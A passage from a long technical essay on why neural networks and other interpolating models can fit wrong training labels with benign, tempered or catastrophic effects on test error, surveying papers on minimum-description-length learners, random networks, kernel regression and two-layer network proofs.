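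Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is close to a straight line, because higher powers are penalised more and are not needed. If the data are pure noise, the curve uses the high powers and passes through every point. This one-line model shows the same contrast that Zhang and colleagues found in neural networks.

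Wilson also presents a Gaussian process that reproduces the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. It fits every training label, and its test accuracy declines steadily as more labels are altered. The experiment comes from earlier work with Pavel Izmailov, *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They trained ten Gaussian processes, each to separate one class from the other nine, and gave each image the class whose model was most confident. They also estimated the marginal likelihood for a 20-layer ResNet and, on a two-class version of the task, for a Gaussian process. Like test accuracy, both estimates fell as the share of altered labels grew.

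This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to neural networks, and the kernel regression in the original paper by Zhang and colleagues also supports this. PAC-Bayes bounds also pass the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, because they give different values for true and random labels. Wilson complains that their update devoted only one sentence to this line of work.

The larger claim is harder to accept. Wilson describes a steady decline in accuracy as "benign overfitting", but Mallinar and colleagues define overfitting as tempered when error stays well above the best possible as data grow. Wilson does not address why the harm settles at that level. A falling marginal likelihood shows little more than the direction of the change, since any model that favours the true labels must give less probability to corrupted ones. Wilson also grants that researchers are only beginning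 to understand how scale and other factors lead neural networks to prefer simple solutions. The old theory explains why such a preference would help, but not where it comes from or how much it should affect test error.

### The shortest program that fits every label

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, take the preference for simplicity to its extreme by studying a learner that returns the shortest computer program that reproduces every training label. They assume two classes and a true rule that some program can compute. If each label flips independently with probability p, they prove that the learner's noisy test error tends to 2p(1 − p) as the training set grows. By the conversion formula for two classes, its test error then tends to p. Plotted against p, this limit is a line of slope one, which Mallinar and colleagues also measured in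 networks.

The result holds even though a program containing the true rule and a list of exceptions would have a test error close to zero, since a new image would almost never be on the list. Such a program is not the shortest, because it must store enough of each listed image to tell it apart from the others.

There is a cheaper way to encode the exceptions. Suppose that there are 50,000 images and 10,000 of them have flipped labels. Imagine a numbered catalogue of random functions, each of which "fires" on a random fifth of all possible images. The program applies the true rule and reverses the answer whenever a chosen function fires. It needs a function that fires on all 10,000 flipped images and on none of the other 40,000. Any one function does so with probability 0.2^10,000 × 0.8^40,000, or about 2^−36,100. Among roughly 2^36,100 functions there should be one that works, and writing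 down its number takes about 36,100 bits. In general the cost is n × H(p), where

**H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).**

The chosen function has no connection with the true rule, so it also fires on about a fifth of new images, and the program gets all of those wrong. A function that fired on only 1% of images would cause far fewer errors. But such functions hardly ever fire on all 10,000 exceptions, and the number identifying one that did would be about 67,000 bits long. The shortest program saves 31,000 bits by using a function that fires more often. The preference for short programs therefore leads to both the true rule and the errors on new images.

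For any other kind of noise, Manoj and Srebro prove that the noisy test error ends up at no more than 1 − 2^(−H(p)). The table compares the limits.

| Share of labels flipped | Lowest possible noisy test error | Shortest program, independent flips | Upper limit, any noise | Test error of shortest program, independent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
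| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

The harm comes from requiring a perfect fit. A learner that balanced length against training error would leave the exceptions unfitted and approach the lowest possible error.

The same counting suggests why Nakkiran and Bansal's networks repeated label noise only on cats. The two researchers had mislabelled 30% of the cats, or 3% of all images. A function that fires on 3% of all images would take about 9,700 bits for 50,000 examples. One that fires on 30% of the 5,000 cats would take 4,400 bits, plus the bits needed to recognise a cat. If recognising a cat takes less than 5,300 bits, the shortest program makes errors only on cats and gets about 30% of new cats wrong, as the Wide ResNet did.

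Nobody could run this learner, because finding the shortest program is impossible in general. Even the catalogue of functions is defined only by a program that would build it by searching an astronomically long list. Networks also sometimes behave differently from this learner. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, the shortest program would have a test error of about 20%, well above the 14.5% of Baygorrea and Gomes's perceptron.

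### Networks with random weights

Random weights produce a similar preference in neural networks, even though the networks are not trained to be short programs. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network fits every training label. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had found in experiments that networks chosen this way generalised about as well as trained ones. Those experiments could use only a few dozen training examples, because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly as examples are added.

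Suppose that a small network, the teacher, labels all the data correctly. On average, guess and check needs at most 1/q guesses, where q is the probability that a random large network computes the same function as the teacher. It therefore in effect chooses among about 1/q rules that were fixed before it saw the data, and ln(1/q) takes the place of description length. To get an error below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

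**n > [ln(1/q) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.**

The probability q can be much larger than the size of the network suggests. Suppose that a network has 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and weights that can each take four values, one of which is zero, and that the teacher has only five hidden units. The large network computes the teacher's function if five of its units copy the teacher's and the other 995 have an outgoing weight of zero. That fixes 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. The remaining 99,500 weights can have any value, because they feed units that don't affect the output. Specifying the 1,500 fixed weights takes 3,000 bits, at two bits each, compared with 202,000 bits for the whole network. About 21,000 examples are therefore enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence, whereas a calculation that counts all the weights would give about 1.4 million.

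In deeper networks, the penalty for extra width is smallest if every unit has its own scaling factor. Setting that one factor to zero switches the unit off, so the penalty is proportional to the number of added units, not the number of added weights. Nobody knows whether real tasks have such small teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the guarantee would match the measured error of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet only if a teacher with one eighth as many channels in each layer, about 241,000 parameters in all, labelled the data perfectly. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists.

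### Adding a device for the exceptions

With wrong labels, no small teacher fits the training set, so in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Itamar Harel and colleagues build a network that does. They join a small network that computes the true rule to a second network that outputs 1 on the flipped training examples and 0 on the others. Two extra layers reverse the rule's answer whenever the second network outputs 1. If its weights are all either 0 or 1, the second network needs only slightly more than n × H(p) of them, so it is nearly as compact as the function from the catalogue.

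It may seem odd that one artificial network should reveal anything about random ones. A simplified version of the argument for two classes, with p = 0.2, has four steps:

1. The combined network fits all n labels and takes about 0.72 × n bits to specify, leaving out smaller terms.
2. A larger network can contain a copy of it, with the spare units switched off and most of their weights free. At least about 2^(−0.72n) of all weight settings therefore fit every label.
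3. A network with test error f fits a wrong label only if it makes a mistake on that image, which has probability f, and fits a correct label with probability 1 − f. It fits the whole training set with probability f^(0.2n) × (1 − f)^(0.8n). For f = 0.01 this is 2^(−1.34n), for f = 0.5 it is 2^(−n), and it is largest for f = 0.2, at 2^(−0.72n).
4. As n grows, networks with a test error far from 0.2 therefore make up a vanishing share of those that fit.

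The artificial network only proves that interpolating settings are common enough. A typical random interpolator need not contain any such device.

When labels are flipped independently, the noisy test error of these random networks therefore tends to 2p(1 − p) and their test error tends to p, as it does for the shortest program. The same is true of the smallest network that fits the labels. This result is more exact than the upper limit for arbitrary noise, and it implies the slope of one even for networks with far more weights than training examples.

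The result holds only under restrictive conditions. The inputs must be strings of zeros and ones, the network needs at least 16 layers, and the required width grows slightly faster than n^(3/4), which is over 3,000 units for 50,000 examples. The total number of units must also stay well below n. The result weakens quickly when weights can take more values. With Q values per weight, Harel and colleagues guarantee only a noisy test error of about 1 − Q^(−H(p)). For four values and p = 0.2 this is 63%, which is worse than guessing. With four values, the guarantee is better than guessing only if fewer than about 11% of labels are wrong.

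Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove the restriction to a fixed set of weight values. If weights vary continuously, a random network has zero probability of containing an exact copy of a smaller one. They therefore let each copied weight vary within a small interval, and prove that the output hardly changes if the small network is stable enough. To handle wrong labels, they add bumps to the function. Each bump changes the output to match the wrong label at one mislabelled training example, and is too narrow to reach the correctly labelled ones.

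Their main results are for regression, where they count an output as wrong if it misses the true function by more than a set tolerance. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d computes the true function, and that an adversary alters m of the n training labels by limited amounts. A random interpolating network of width W and depth D then has an error of at most about

**W × (wD + m) × d / n,**

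apart from constants and logarithms. With more data, the part that comes from the true function can shrink. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, m grows along with n, and the limit cannot fall below roughly W times that share.

The factor W makes this a weak guarantee. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the layers are 100 units wide, the limit is 100% before any constants. The factor arises because each unit in the copied network connects to all the spare units in the next layer, and these connections must stay weak to keep the spare units off. Memorising one more example therefore constrains about W weights. The networks of Harel and colleagues avoid this because each unit has its own switch. So the factor probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of wide networks. The result also holds only for particular training set sizes, not for arbitrarily large n, because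 the guarantee slowly worsens again as n grows. It shows that random interpolation can still generalise with a small number of wrong labels, even if an adversary chooses them, but it does not predict a slope.

### Does a bound that follows the error explain it?

Bounds based on description length have a limit that better compression cannot remove. If n labels flip independently at rate p, describing any rule that fits them also describes the flips, which takes at least about n × H(p) bits on average. At p = 0.2, this keeps the sharper bound for an interpolating rule at or above about 0.39. The weighted neighbour vote of Belkin and colleagues fits every label, and its noisy test error tends to 0.20. The error of one-neighbour classification tends to 0.32. Because the bound is at least 0.39 for both, it can't distinguish a method that avoids the harm of wrong labels from one that is fully exposed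 to it. Marginal-likelihood bounds have the same limit for the same reason.

The results on shortest programs and random binary networks come closer to an explanation, because they derive the test error itself from a way of selecting among rules that fit every training label. They explain the behaviour of trained networks only if gradient descent selects rules in a similar way.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that the preference matters, because its experiments changed the preference's strength. The team trained ten-layer networks on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. The networks learned from 64 strings and had to predict the other 64, so 2^64 functions fitted the training data. The team estimated how often each function occurs by sampling 100 million random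 networks, and measured its complexity by how well a compression algorithm could shorten its table of outputs. Simple functions were far more common. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakened this preference, and the trained networks then did much worse on simple targets. On very complex targets, networks did badly with either distribution.

Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so the probability of each function has to halve with each bit to offset the increase. The preference was strong enough to do this in the standard networks but not in the altered ones. Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, using only the random-network probabilities and the errors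 of the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity. The prediction captured the main trends for both kinds of network.

So on this small task, trained networks resembled random ones that fit the same data, but the labels were all correct. Even if a preference for simple functions is strong enough to find a simple rule, we can infer little from that about how the network will store exceptions to the rule, and the slope depends on how much those exceptions affect new examples. No comparable test exists with wrong labels, because guess and check is impossible at the scale of the experiments that measured the slope.

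Wilson cites the success of guess and check to argue that the optimiser's own preferences can improve generalisation but are not necessary for it. This is plausible for correct labels, but when some labels are wrong, the optimiser and the length of training also determine how many of the wrong labels the network fits. The theory of random interpolators applies only to networks that have fitted every label. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs with 80% wrong labels, it can therefore account for the final test error of 80% but not for the 14% error early in training.

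## When does fitting wrong labels do no harm?

The shortest program that fits every label and the weighted neighbour vote of Belkin and colleagues both fit all the noise, but with enough data only the vote avoids harm from it. The harm must therefore depend on how fitting the noise changes predictions on other examples. Overfitting is benign when a model follows the true pattern overall and fits each wrong label with a change that hardly affects its predictions on new examples.

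With few input dimensions, that change can be a narrow spike around the mislabelled example, as in the weighted vote, but the spike must have the right shape to be harmless. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) shows that overfitting in such votes can be benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on a setting that controls how steeply the weights fall with distance. If they fall very steeply, the rule in effect copies the nearest label. If they fall too gently, the many distant examples outweigh the few nearby ones.

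With many dimensions, a model can spread the change thinly over thousands of directions, as Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier did. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes benign overfitting as noise that a model stores but does not express in its predictions.

### Linear regression with many weak directions

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when this spreading succeeds. In their setting, each label is x·θ* plus random noise with variance σ², where x is the input and θ* is the best possible list of weights. There are more input directions than training examples, so many weight lists fit every label exactly. They study the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero. Its excess error is its average squared error on new examples minus that of θ*.

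The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the separate directions of the data, known as the eigenvalues of the covariance. After setting aside the k strongest directions, Bartlett and colleagues count the remaining ones in two ways, called effective ranks:

**r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}**

**R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)**

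If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If each variance is half the one before, r_k is 2 and R_k is 3 for every k, even with infinitely many directions, because the first few remaining directions contain nearly all the remaining variance.

Let n be the number of training examples and k* the smallest k for which r_k is at least b × n, where b is a constant above 1. If no such k exists, or if k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant multiple of σ², and overfitting is not benign. Otherwise the noise contributes, up to constant factors,

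**σ² × (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).**

The term k*/n is the usual error in estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The term n/R_{k*} is the error from fitting the rest of the noise in the weak directions. A minimum-norm solution also slightly distorts θ*, which adds excess error that does not come from noise. This added error is small if r₀ is small compared with n.

Suppose there are 100 examples, one strong direction with variance 1, and 10,000 weak directions with variance 1/10,000 each. Then r₀ is 2, which is too small, but r₁ is 10,000, or 100 times the number of examples. As long as b is at most 100, k* is therefore 1. R₁ is also 10,000, so the noise term is 1/100 + 100/10,000, or 0.02 times the noise variance, up to constants. The same figure comes from following the noise through the model:

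1. The model estimates the strong direction's weight from 100 noisy labels. The average squared error from this is about σ²/100.
2. The weak parts of the training inputs each have a length of about 1 and are almost perpendicular to one another. The model can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a multiple of that example's weak part to the weights, which barely changes its output on the other 99.
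3. The weak part of a new input has a dot product of only about ±0.01 with each of those additions. The 100 contributions have random signs and add up to about 0.1σ, which adds another 0.01σ² to the squared error.

The second and third steps need far more weak directions than examples. When a regression model has exactly as many parameters as examples, it has no spare directions across which the noise can spread, and Mallinar and colleagues classify this case as catastrophic.

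Whether overfitting is benign also depends on how quickly the variances fall across directions. If the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, and the kth largest variance falls roughly as a power of k, overfitting is benign only if the variances fall almost as slowly as 1/k, with just enough extra decay to keep their sum finite. Bartlett and colleagues regard this case as unusual. They find a much wider range of benign cases when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The variances may then fall very quickly, provided that a small, equal amount is added to each one. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), however, argues that benign overfitting should not be expected in general for linear regression with squared error.

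### From benign to catastrophic in kernel regression

Kernel regression is linear regression on a long, often infinite, list of features computed from the input, so it has eigenvalues too. Mallinar and colleagues calculated what happens as the training set grows while the eigenvalues stay fixed. They started from a formula that physicists' methods had produced, which is not fully rigorous but matches simulations closely. It gives each feature a score L_i between 0 and 1 for how completely the model learns it:

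**L_i = λ_i / (λ_i + κ).**

Without regularisation, the number κ takes whatever value makes the scores add up to n. As n grows, the error in learning the true function becomes negligible and the squared error on new, noisy labels approaches

**σ² × n / (n − sum of the squared scores).**

If the eigenvalues fall very quickly, nearly every score is close to 0 or 1. Squaring hardly changes such scores, so their squares also add up to almost n and the error becomes very large. If the eigenvalues fall very slowly, the total of n is spread over a huge number of tiny scores. Their squares add up to almost nothing, so the error is close to σ², the lowest possible. For eigenvalues that fall as i^−α, replacing the sums with integrals gives a total of (1 − 1/α) × n for the squared scores, so the limiting error is exactly ασ².

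| Eigenvalues | Sum of squared scores | Limiting error | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i × (log i)^α), with α > 1 | A vanishing share of n | σ² | Benign |
| i^−α, with α > 1 | (1 − 1/α) × n | ασ² | Tempered |
| i^(−log i), or falling faster | Almost n | Infinite | Catastrophic |

These errors include the noise in the test labels, so the harm from fitting the training noise is (α − 1)σ².

The Laplace and Gaussian kernels, both common, fall into different rows. The Laplace kernel measures similarity as e^(−distance/w), where w sets the scale. In d dimensions its eigenvalues fall with α = (d + 1)/d, so the limiting error is 2σ² in one dimension and 1.1σ² in ten. The Gaussian kernel squares the distance in the exponent. This makes the function much smoother, and the eigenvalues fall faster than any power, so without regularisation the error grows without limit, although higher dimensions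 delayed the growth in the simulations. A fixed penalty on the norm makes either kernel benign, but the model then no longer fits every label. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no standard kernel that fits every label benignly in a fixed number of dimensions.

In one dimension, a direct calculation also shows tempered overfitting, but with a lower total error than the formula's 2σ². With many training points, the Laplace kernel in effect draws straight lines between neighbouring labels. At a fraction t of the way from one training point to the next, the prediction includes (1 − t) times the first label's noise and t times the second's. The averages of (1 − t)² and t² are both 1/3, so the harm is 0.67σ² and the total error is 1.67σ². The formula treats the features as independent, normally distributed variables, and Mallinar and colleagues warn that this assumption needs checking for each kernel.

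The theory also applies to very wide, fully connected ReLU networks that behave like kernels, because the eigenvalues of their kernels fall at the same rate as the Laplace kernel's. But it predicts less harm than the image experiments found. Suppose that a fifth of the labels, coded as +1 and −1, are flipped, and that the data have 20 dimensions. The noise variance is 0.64, so the predicted harm, measured as the average squared distance from the ideal output, is 0.64/20, or 0.032. The ideal output for an example of class +1 is 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), so a prediction has the wrong sign only if it misses by at least 0.6. At most 9% of predictions on new examples can miss by that much (0.032/0.36). In the experiments, the test error roughly equalled the fraction of wrong labels, which would make it 20% here.

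### Smooth functions and other norms

Why does smooth interpolation remain harmful in a fixed number of dimensions? Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, answer this for a broad range of methods, not only kernels. They measure smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which adds up the size of a function and of its derivatives up to some order. They then consider every interpolating function whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The argument has three parts:

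- With n training points in d dimensions, neighbouring points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, so each has about 1/n of the space to itself.
- A function that bends to meet a wrong label can return to the true pattern within that space, but its limited norm keeps it from returning much faster. It is therefore wrong over a region with a volume proportional to 1/n.
- The number of wrong labels is proportional to n, so the total volume of these regions does not shrink as data are added.

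The proof covers only a limited range of derivative orders. The guaranteed harm also shrinks as the interpolating function is allowed to be rougher, which is consistent with the success of the weighted vote, whose function has sharp spikes.

A neural network can be made to produce such spikes. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network can fit noisy labels exactly while its error approaches the best possible, even when the number of dimensions is fixed. They start some hidden units with ordinary random weights and others with weights that make them respond only to inputs in a small patch of the sphere on which the data lie. The patches shrink as the training set grows. Training then leads to a smooth function, much like regression with a penalty, plus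 a local spike for each remaining error. Fixed dimension alone therefore does not make networks tempered. The result is little evidence about networks with standard starting weights, because the local units were added to produce the spikes.

Other optimisers can favour other norms. In some settings, Adam finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the linear theory to these cases using the ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' sizes. Setting p = 2 gives the ordinary norm, and p = ∞ gives the size of the largest weight. For every p above 1, overfitting can be benign under conditions similar to those for the ordinary norm, but the theorem requires more weak directions as p gets closer to 1. For p = 2 or more, the number of weak directions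 has to grow faster than the number of training examples, n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For p = 1.2, it has to grow faster than n³.

Barzilai and Shamir show that benign overfitting can fail for p = 1, the norm that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. When each input coordinate is a scaled coin flip, the excess error can grow in proportion to σ² × log n. Earlier proofs of benign overfitting for this norm had assumed inputs drawn from a bell curve, as had most theory for norms other than the ordinary one, so this result is a reason to be careful about applying that theory to real data.

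### Proofs for two-layer networks

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that benign overfitting also occurs in networks that do not behave like kernels. Their data form two clusters, one per class, centred at μ and −μ. An adversary may flip a small constant share η of the labels. A two-layer network trains by ordinary gradient descent, with its output weights fixed and with units that, unlike ReLUs, still respond slightly to negative inputs. The theorem says that, with high probability, the network fits every training label and has a noisy test error of at most

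**η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (C × dimension)),**

where C is a constant. A perfect classifier could have a noisy test error of η, so only the exponential term represents harm.

The proof requires at least about n² log n dimensions, and at least about n‖μ‖². With that many dimensions, the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so fitting one example hardly affects the rest. Frei and colleagues show that the loss on every example then falls at roughly the same rate throughout training, which keeps the few wrongly labelled examples from dominating the weights.

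If all the constants are 1, then with 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions and each centre at distance 10 from the origin, the exponential term is about 0.0001. A flat boundary halfway between the centres would separate the classes almost perfectly, because the centres are 20 apart and examples vary by only about 1 along the line that joins them. This is true even though a typical example lies about 316 from its own centre, which makes the clusters seem to overlap almost completely. The true rule is therefore linear, although the network is not.

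*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) studies another kind of data, in which one patch of each input contains the signal and another contains noise. It proves that an interpolating network changes sharply from predicting badly to predicting well as the ratio of signal to noise rises past a threshold. As Frei and colleagues point out, all the labels in this data are correct. The harm comes from memorising irrelevant parts of the input, so the result does not apply directly to wrong labels.

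Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, isolate the effect of input dimension. They use the task on which Mallinar and colleagues' networks failed, where every true label is the same and a share p of the training labels is flipped. For one-dimensional inputs, they prove that overfitting is tempered. For any solution that gradient descent can converge to, the test error in the limit lies between constant multiples of p⁵ and √p, a wide range, since p⁵ is 0.00001 and √p is 0.32 when p = 0.1.

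If the solution is also a local minimum of the weight norm among networks that fit the data with a fixed margin, test error is proportional to p. This is because, next to an isolated wrong label, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at the mislabelled point to +1 at its correctly labelled neighbour. The output crosses zero halfway, so the network misclassifies half of the gap, as it would if it copied the nearest label.

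In high dimensions, a network can use its bias terms (constants added inside the hidden units) to answer +1 everywhere, and adjust its output only for the wrongly labelled examples, one at a time. Its squared norm then grows only with the number of wrong labels. If few labels are wrong, this norm is much smaller than if the network fitted each correct label separately, which would make the squared norm grow with the number of correct labels. A new input is almost perpendicular to all the adjustments, so the network gives it the right answer. This proof requires the dimension to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples, and it assumes that training ends with a norm not far above the smallest possible.

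Bias terms are essential to this solution. Kornowski and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden units and no biases gets at least half of new inputs wrong as soon as it fits one wrong label. But in linear classifiers, a bias term can make the conditions stricter. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) treats the bias as an extra coordinate that all examples share, which makes them less perpendicular. Kondo's theorem can therefore require more dimensions, although the requirement stays the same when the inputs vary equally in every direction. The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so the bias may do less harm in practice than they suggest.

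Kornowski and colleagues also ran experiments between the two extremes, training networks on 500 or 2,000 points and increasing the number of dimensions. Test error moved gradually from being proportional to p, the share of wrong labels, towards zero. With 500 points, fitting a small share of wrong labels did little harm at 10,000 dimensions, although the theorem would require about 250,000. When close to half of the labels were wrong, test error stayed well above zero even at the highest dimensions. Changing the number of hidden units from 50 to 3,000 made almost no difference.

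### Do photographs meet the conditions?

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Leaving constants aside, the condition of Frei and colleagues requires n² log n dimensions, which is about 27 billion for the 50,000 training images. With 3,072 dimensions, it allows only about 30 images. The experiments of Kornowski and colleagues suggest that the proofs require far more dimensions than necessary, but the harm in those experiments was small only when dimensions outnumbered examples. In CIFAR-10, examples outnumber dimensions by 16 to one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar colours, so the images vary in fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

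The classes are not well separated in the required sense either. If they formed clusters that a flat boundary could divide, the perceptrons that Zhang and colleagues trained on correct labels would not have misclassified about half of the test images. A convolutional network might turn the images into features that do form such clusters, but the theorems assume the clusters exist in the input and do not show that training creates them. Bartlett and colleagues are also cautious about their result, because their theorem requires features built from independent components. Very wide networks behave like linear models with a huge number of features, but those features are not built that way.

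Mallinar and colleagues object more generally that much of the theory assumes the number of dimensions grows with the training set, whereas in practice the task stays the same and only the amount of data grows. In that limit, they found tempered overfitting in every interpolating network they tested. The two sets of results are compatible, because fitting the noise can do little harm when the dataset is small relative to its dimension, but more harm as data are added.

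In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, using 500 passes through the ImageNet data instead of the usual 90. On CIFAR-10, fitting the training set completely did not reduce performance on held-out images. On ImageNet, the loss on held-out images fell and then rose as the network fitted more of the training data, so the best model came from the middle of training.

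Wen and colleagues suspected that overfitting does harm on ImageNet because many of its labels are wrong and the network has too few parameters. Theirs had about ten per image. They analysed a linear classifier that fits every training label, on data from two bell-curve clusters, with the number of parameters a fixed multiple of the number of examples. If all the labels are correct, test error tends to zero as the number of examples grows. If a fixed share of them is wrong, test error stays above a positive constant. Earlier proofs that overfitting can be benign on similar data with wrong labels apply when the number of parameters grows faster than the number of examples. A linear classifier has as many parameters as input dimensions, so we can't tell from this theory which of the two matters for a network.

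When Wen and colleagues flipped 10 to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy on held-out images rose and then fell sharply during training, and the fall was steeper with more noise. This supports their explanation, but their comparison between the two datasets is weaker than it looks. They call overfitting benign if performance does not drop as the model fits more examples, which is a looser standard than requiring error to approach the lowest possible level. The original CIFAR-10 has very few wrong labels, so meeting that standard there shows little about fitting noise. The ImageNet result concerns loss, which can rise when a network becomes more confident in its mistakes without making more of them.

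### Harm from small, deliberate changes

Fitting the noise can raise adversarial error even when it leaves test error unchanged, because small, deliberate changes to an input then cause errors more easily. In the linear example with 100 training points and 10,000 weak directions, the additions that fit the noise have a combined length of about 10σ, because 100 nearly perpendicular pieces of length σ add up to √100 × σ. A new input points almost at random relative to their sum, so its prediction changes by only about 0.1σ. But if an adversary moves the input along that sum by 0.1, which is a tenth of the length of the input's weak part, the prediction changes by σ.

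More data make this worse. With 10,000 examples, and enough extra weak directions to keep overfitting benign, the combined length is 100σ, and a move of 0.01 has the same effect. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result, that adversarial error can grow without limit while ordinary error approaches the best possible, even if the true function is itself robust to small changes. In the theorem, this growth comes from the fitted noise.

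In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal and colleagues identified fitted label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks, but found that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. Paleka and Sanyal later strengthened the theorem behind this work and showed that a method's preference for some functions over others can greatly increase the damage. They also cite evidence that networks trained on deliberately altered inputs, a method called adversarial training, do not memorise label noise. Resistance to small input changes therefore seems hard to combine with a perfect fit to wrong labels.

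Ranade and Sahai (2026) show in *The Fourth Quadrant* that an exact fit can do harm even when every label is correct. In their simplified linear model, all training inputs share one signal direction, and each also has a large irrelevant part perpendicular to those of the other inputs. With a signal variance of 100 and 50,000 irrelevant directions, the minimum-norm interpolating model needs 500 examples to reach a squared error of about 0.25, compared with an error of 1 for always answering zero. The best combination of the training inputs needs only about 15 examples to reach the same error, but it overshoots the training labels and fits them worse than always answering zero. The irrelevant part that remains in the weights also makes the model sensitive to adversarial changes, so label noise cannot be the only source of this sensitivity.

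### When a few wrong labels help

Wrong labels can even improve a model if correct ones would push its weights to extreme values. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies classifiers that estimate the probability of each class by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, the best weights are infinitely large, because raising the confidence of every prediction always makes the labels more probable.

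A few flipped labels keep a classifier's weights from growing without limit. Suppose that 1,000 examples have identical inputs and all belong to class one. The estimated odds of class one are then infinite. Flipping ten of the labels lowers the estimated odds to 99 to 1, which corresponds to a finite weight. The wrong labels act like weight decay, because they penalise extreme confidence.

Lee and Barber find that the number of wrong labels that can help grows only with the square root of the number of examples. Leaving constants aside, this is about 100 labels in 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Wrong labels also help only if the model can't fit them. With more input dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate any labelling perfectly, so the best weights would still be infinite after a few labels were flipped. This kind of regularisation therefore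 fails in the high-dimensional settings where fitting wrong labels does no harm.

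## Do longer training and larger networks make the harm worse?

Longer training and larger networks make it easier to fit wrong labels, but it is less clear whether they raise test error. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks did far better early in training than at the end, when they had fitted their wrong labels. If all networks behaved this way, anyone with noisy labels should stop training early, and perhaps choose a network too small to fit the noise. But in some recent experiments, large networks did best after they had fitted every random label.

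### Shared patterns first, exceptions later

Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20 and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, then tracked accuracy on held-out images. That accuracy peaked while the networks were still getting many training labels wrong, and fell as they fitted the rest. As the networks moved from learning real patterns to fitting noise, the share of held-out images whose predicted class could be changed by shifting each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 255, also rose sharply. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple, shared patterns before they memorise. On one arithmetic task, however, networks fitted the wrong labels first.

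The usual explanation, given in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), is the one Rolnick and colleagues gave for large batches: the pulls from wrong labels partly cancel. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 training photographs all show cats and look much alike, so that each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.99 to every other. Eighty have the correct label, +1, and twenty have the wrong label, −1. The labels are then the sum of two patterns:

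- **The average:** 0.6 for every photograph.
- **The exceptions:** an extra 0.4 for each correct label and −1.6 for each wrong one.

With squared error and fixed similarities, each step of gradient descent changes the output on a photograph by the step size times the sum of the errors on all 100 photographs, each weighted by its similarity to that photograph. Errors in the average pattern are the same on every photograph, so their total weight is 1 + 99 × 0.99, or about 99. Errors in the exceptions sum to zero, so the errors on the other 99 photographs cancel most of each photograph's own error, leaving a weight of 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. With a step size of 0.01, one step removes 99% of the remaining error in the average but only 0.01% of the error in the exceptions.

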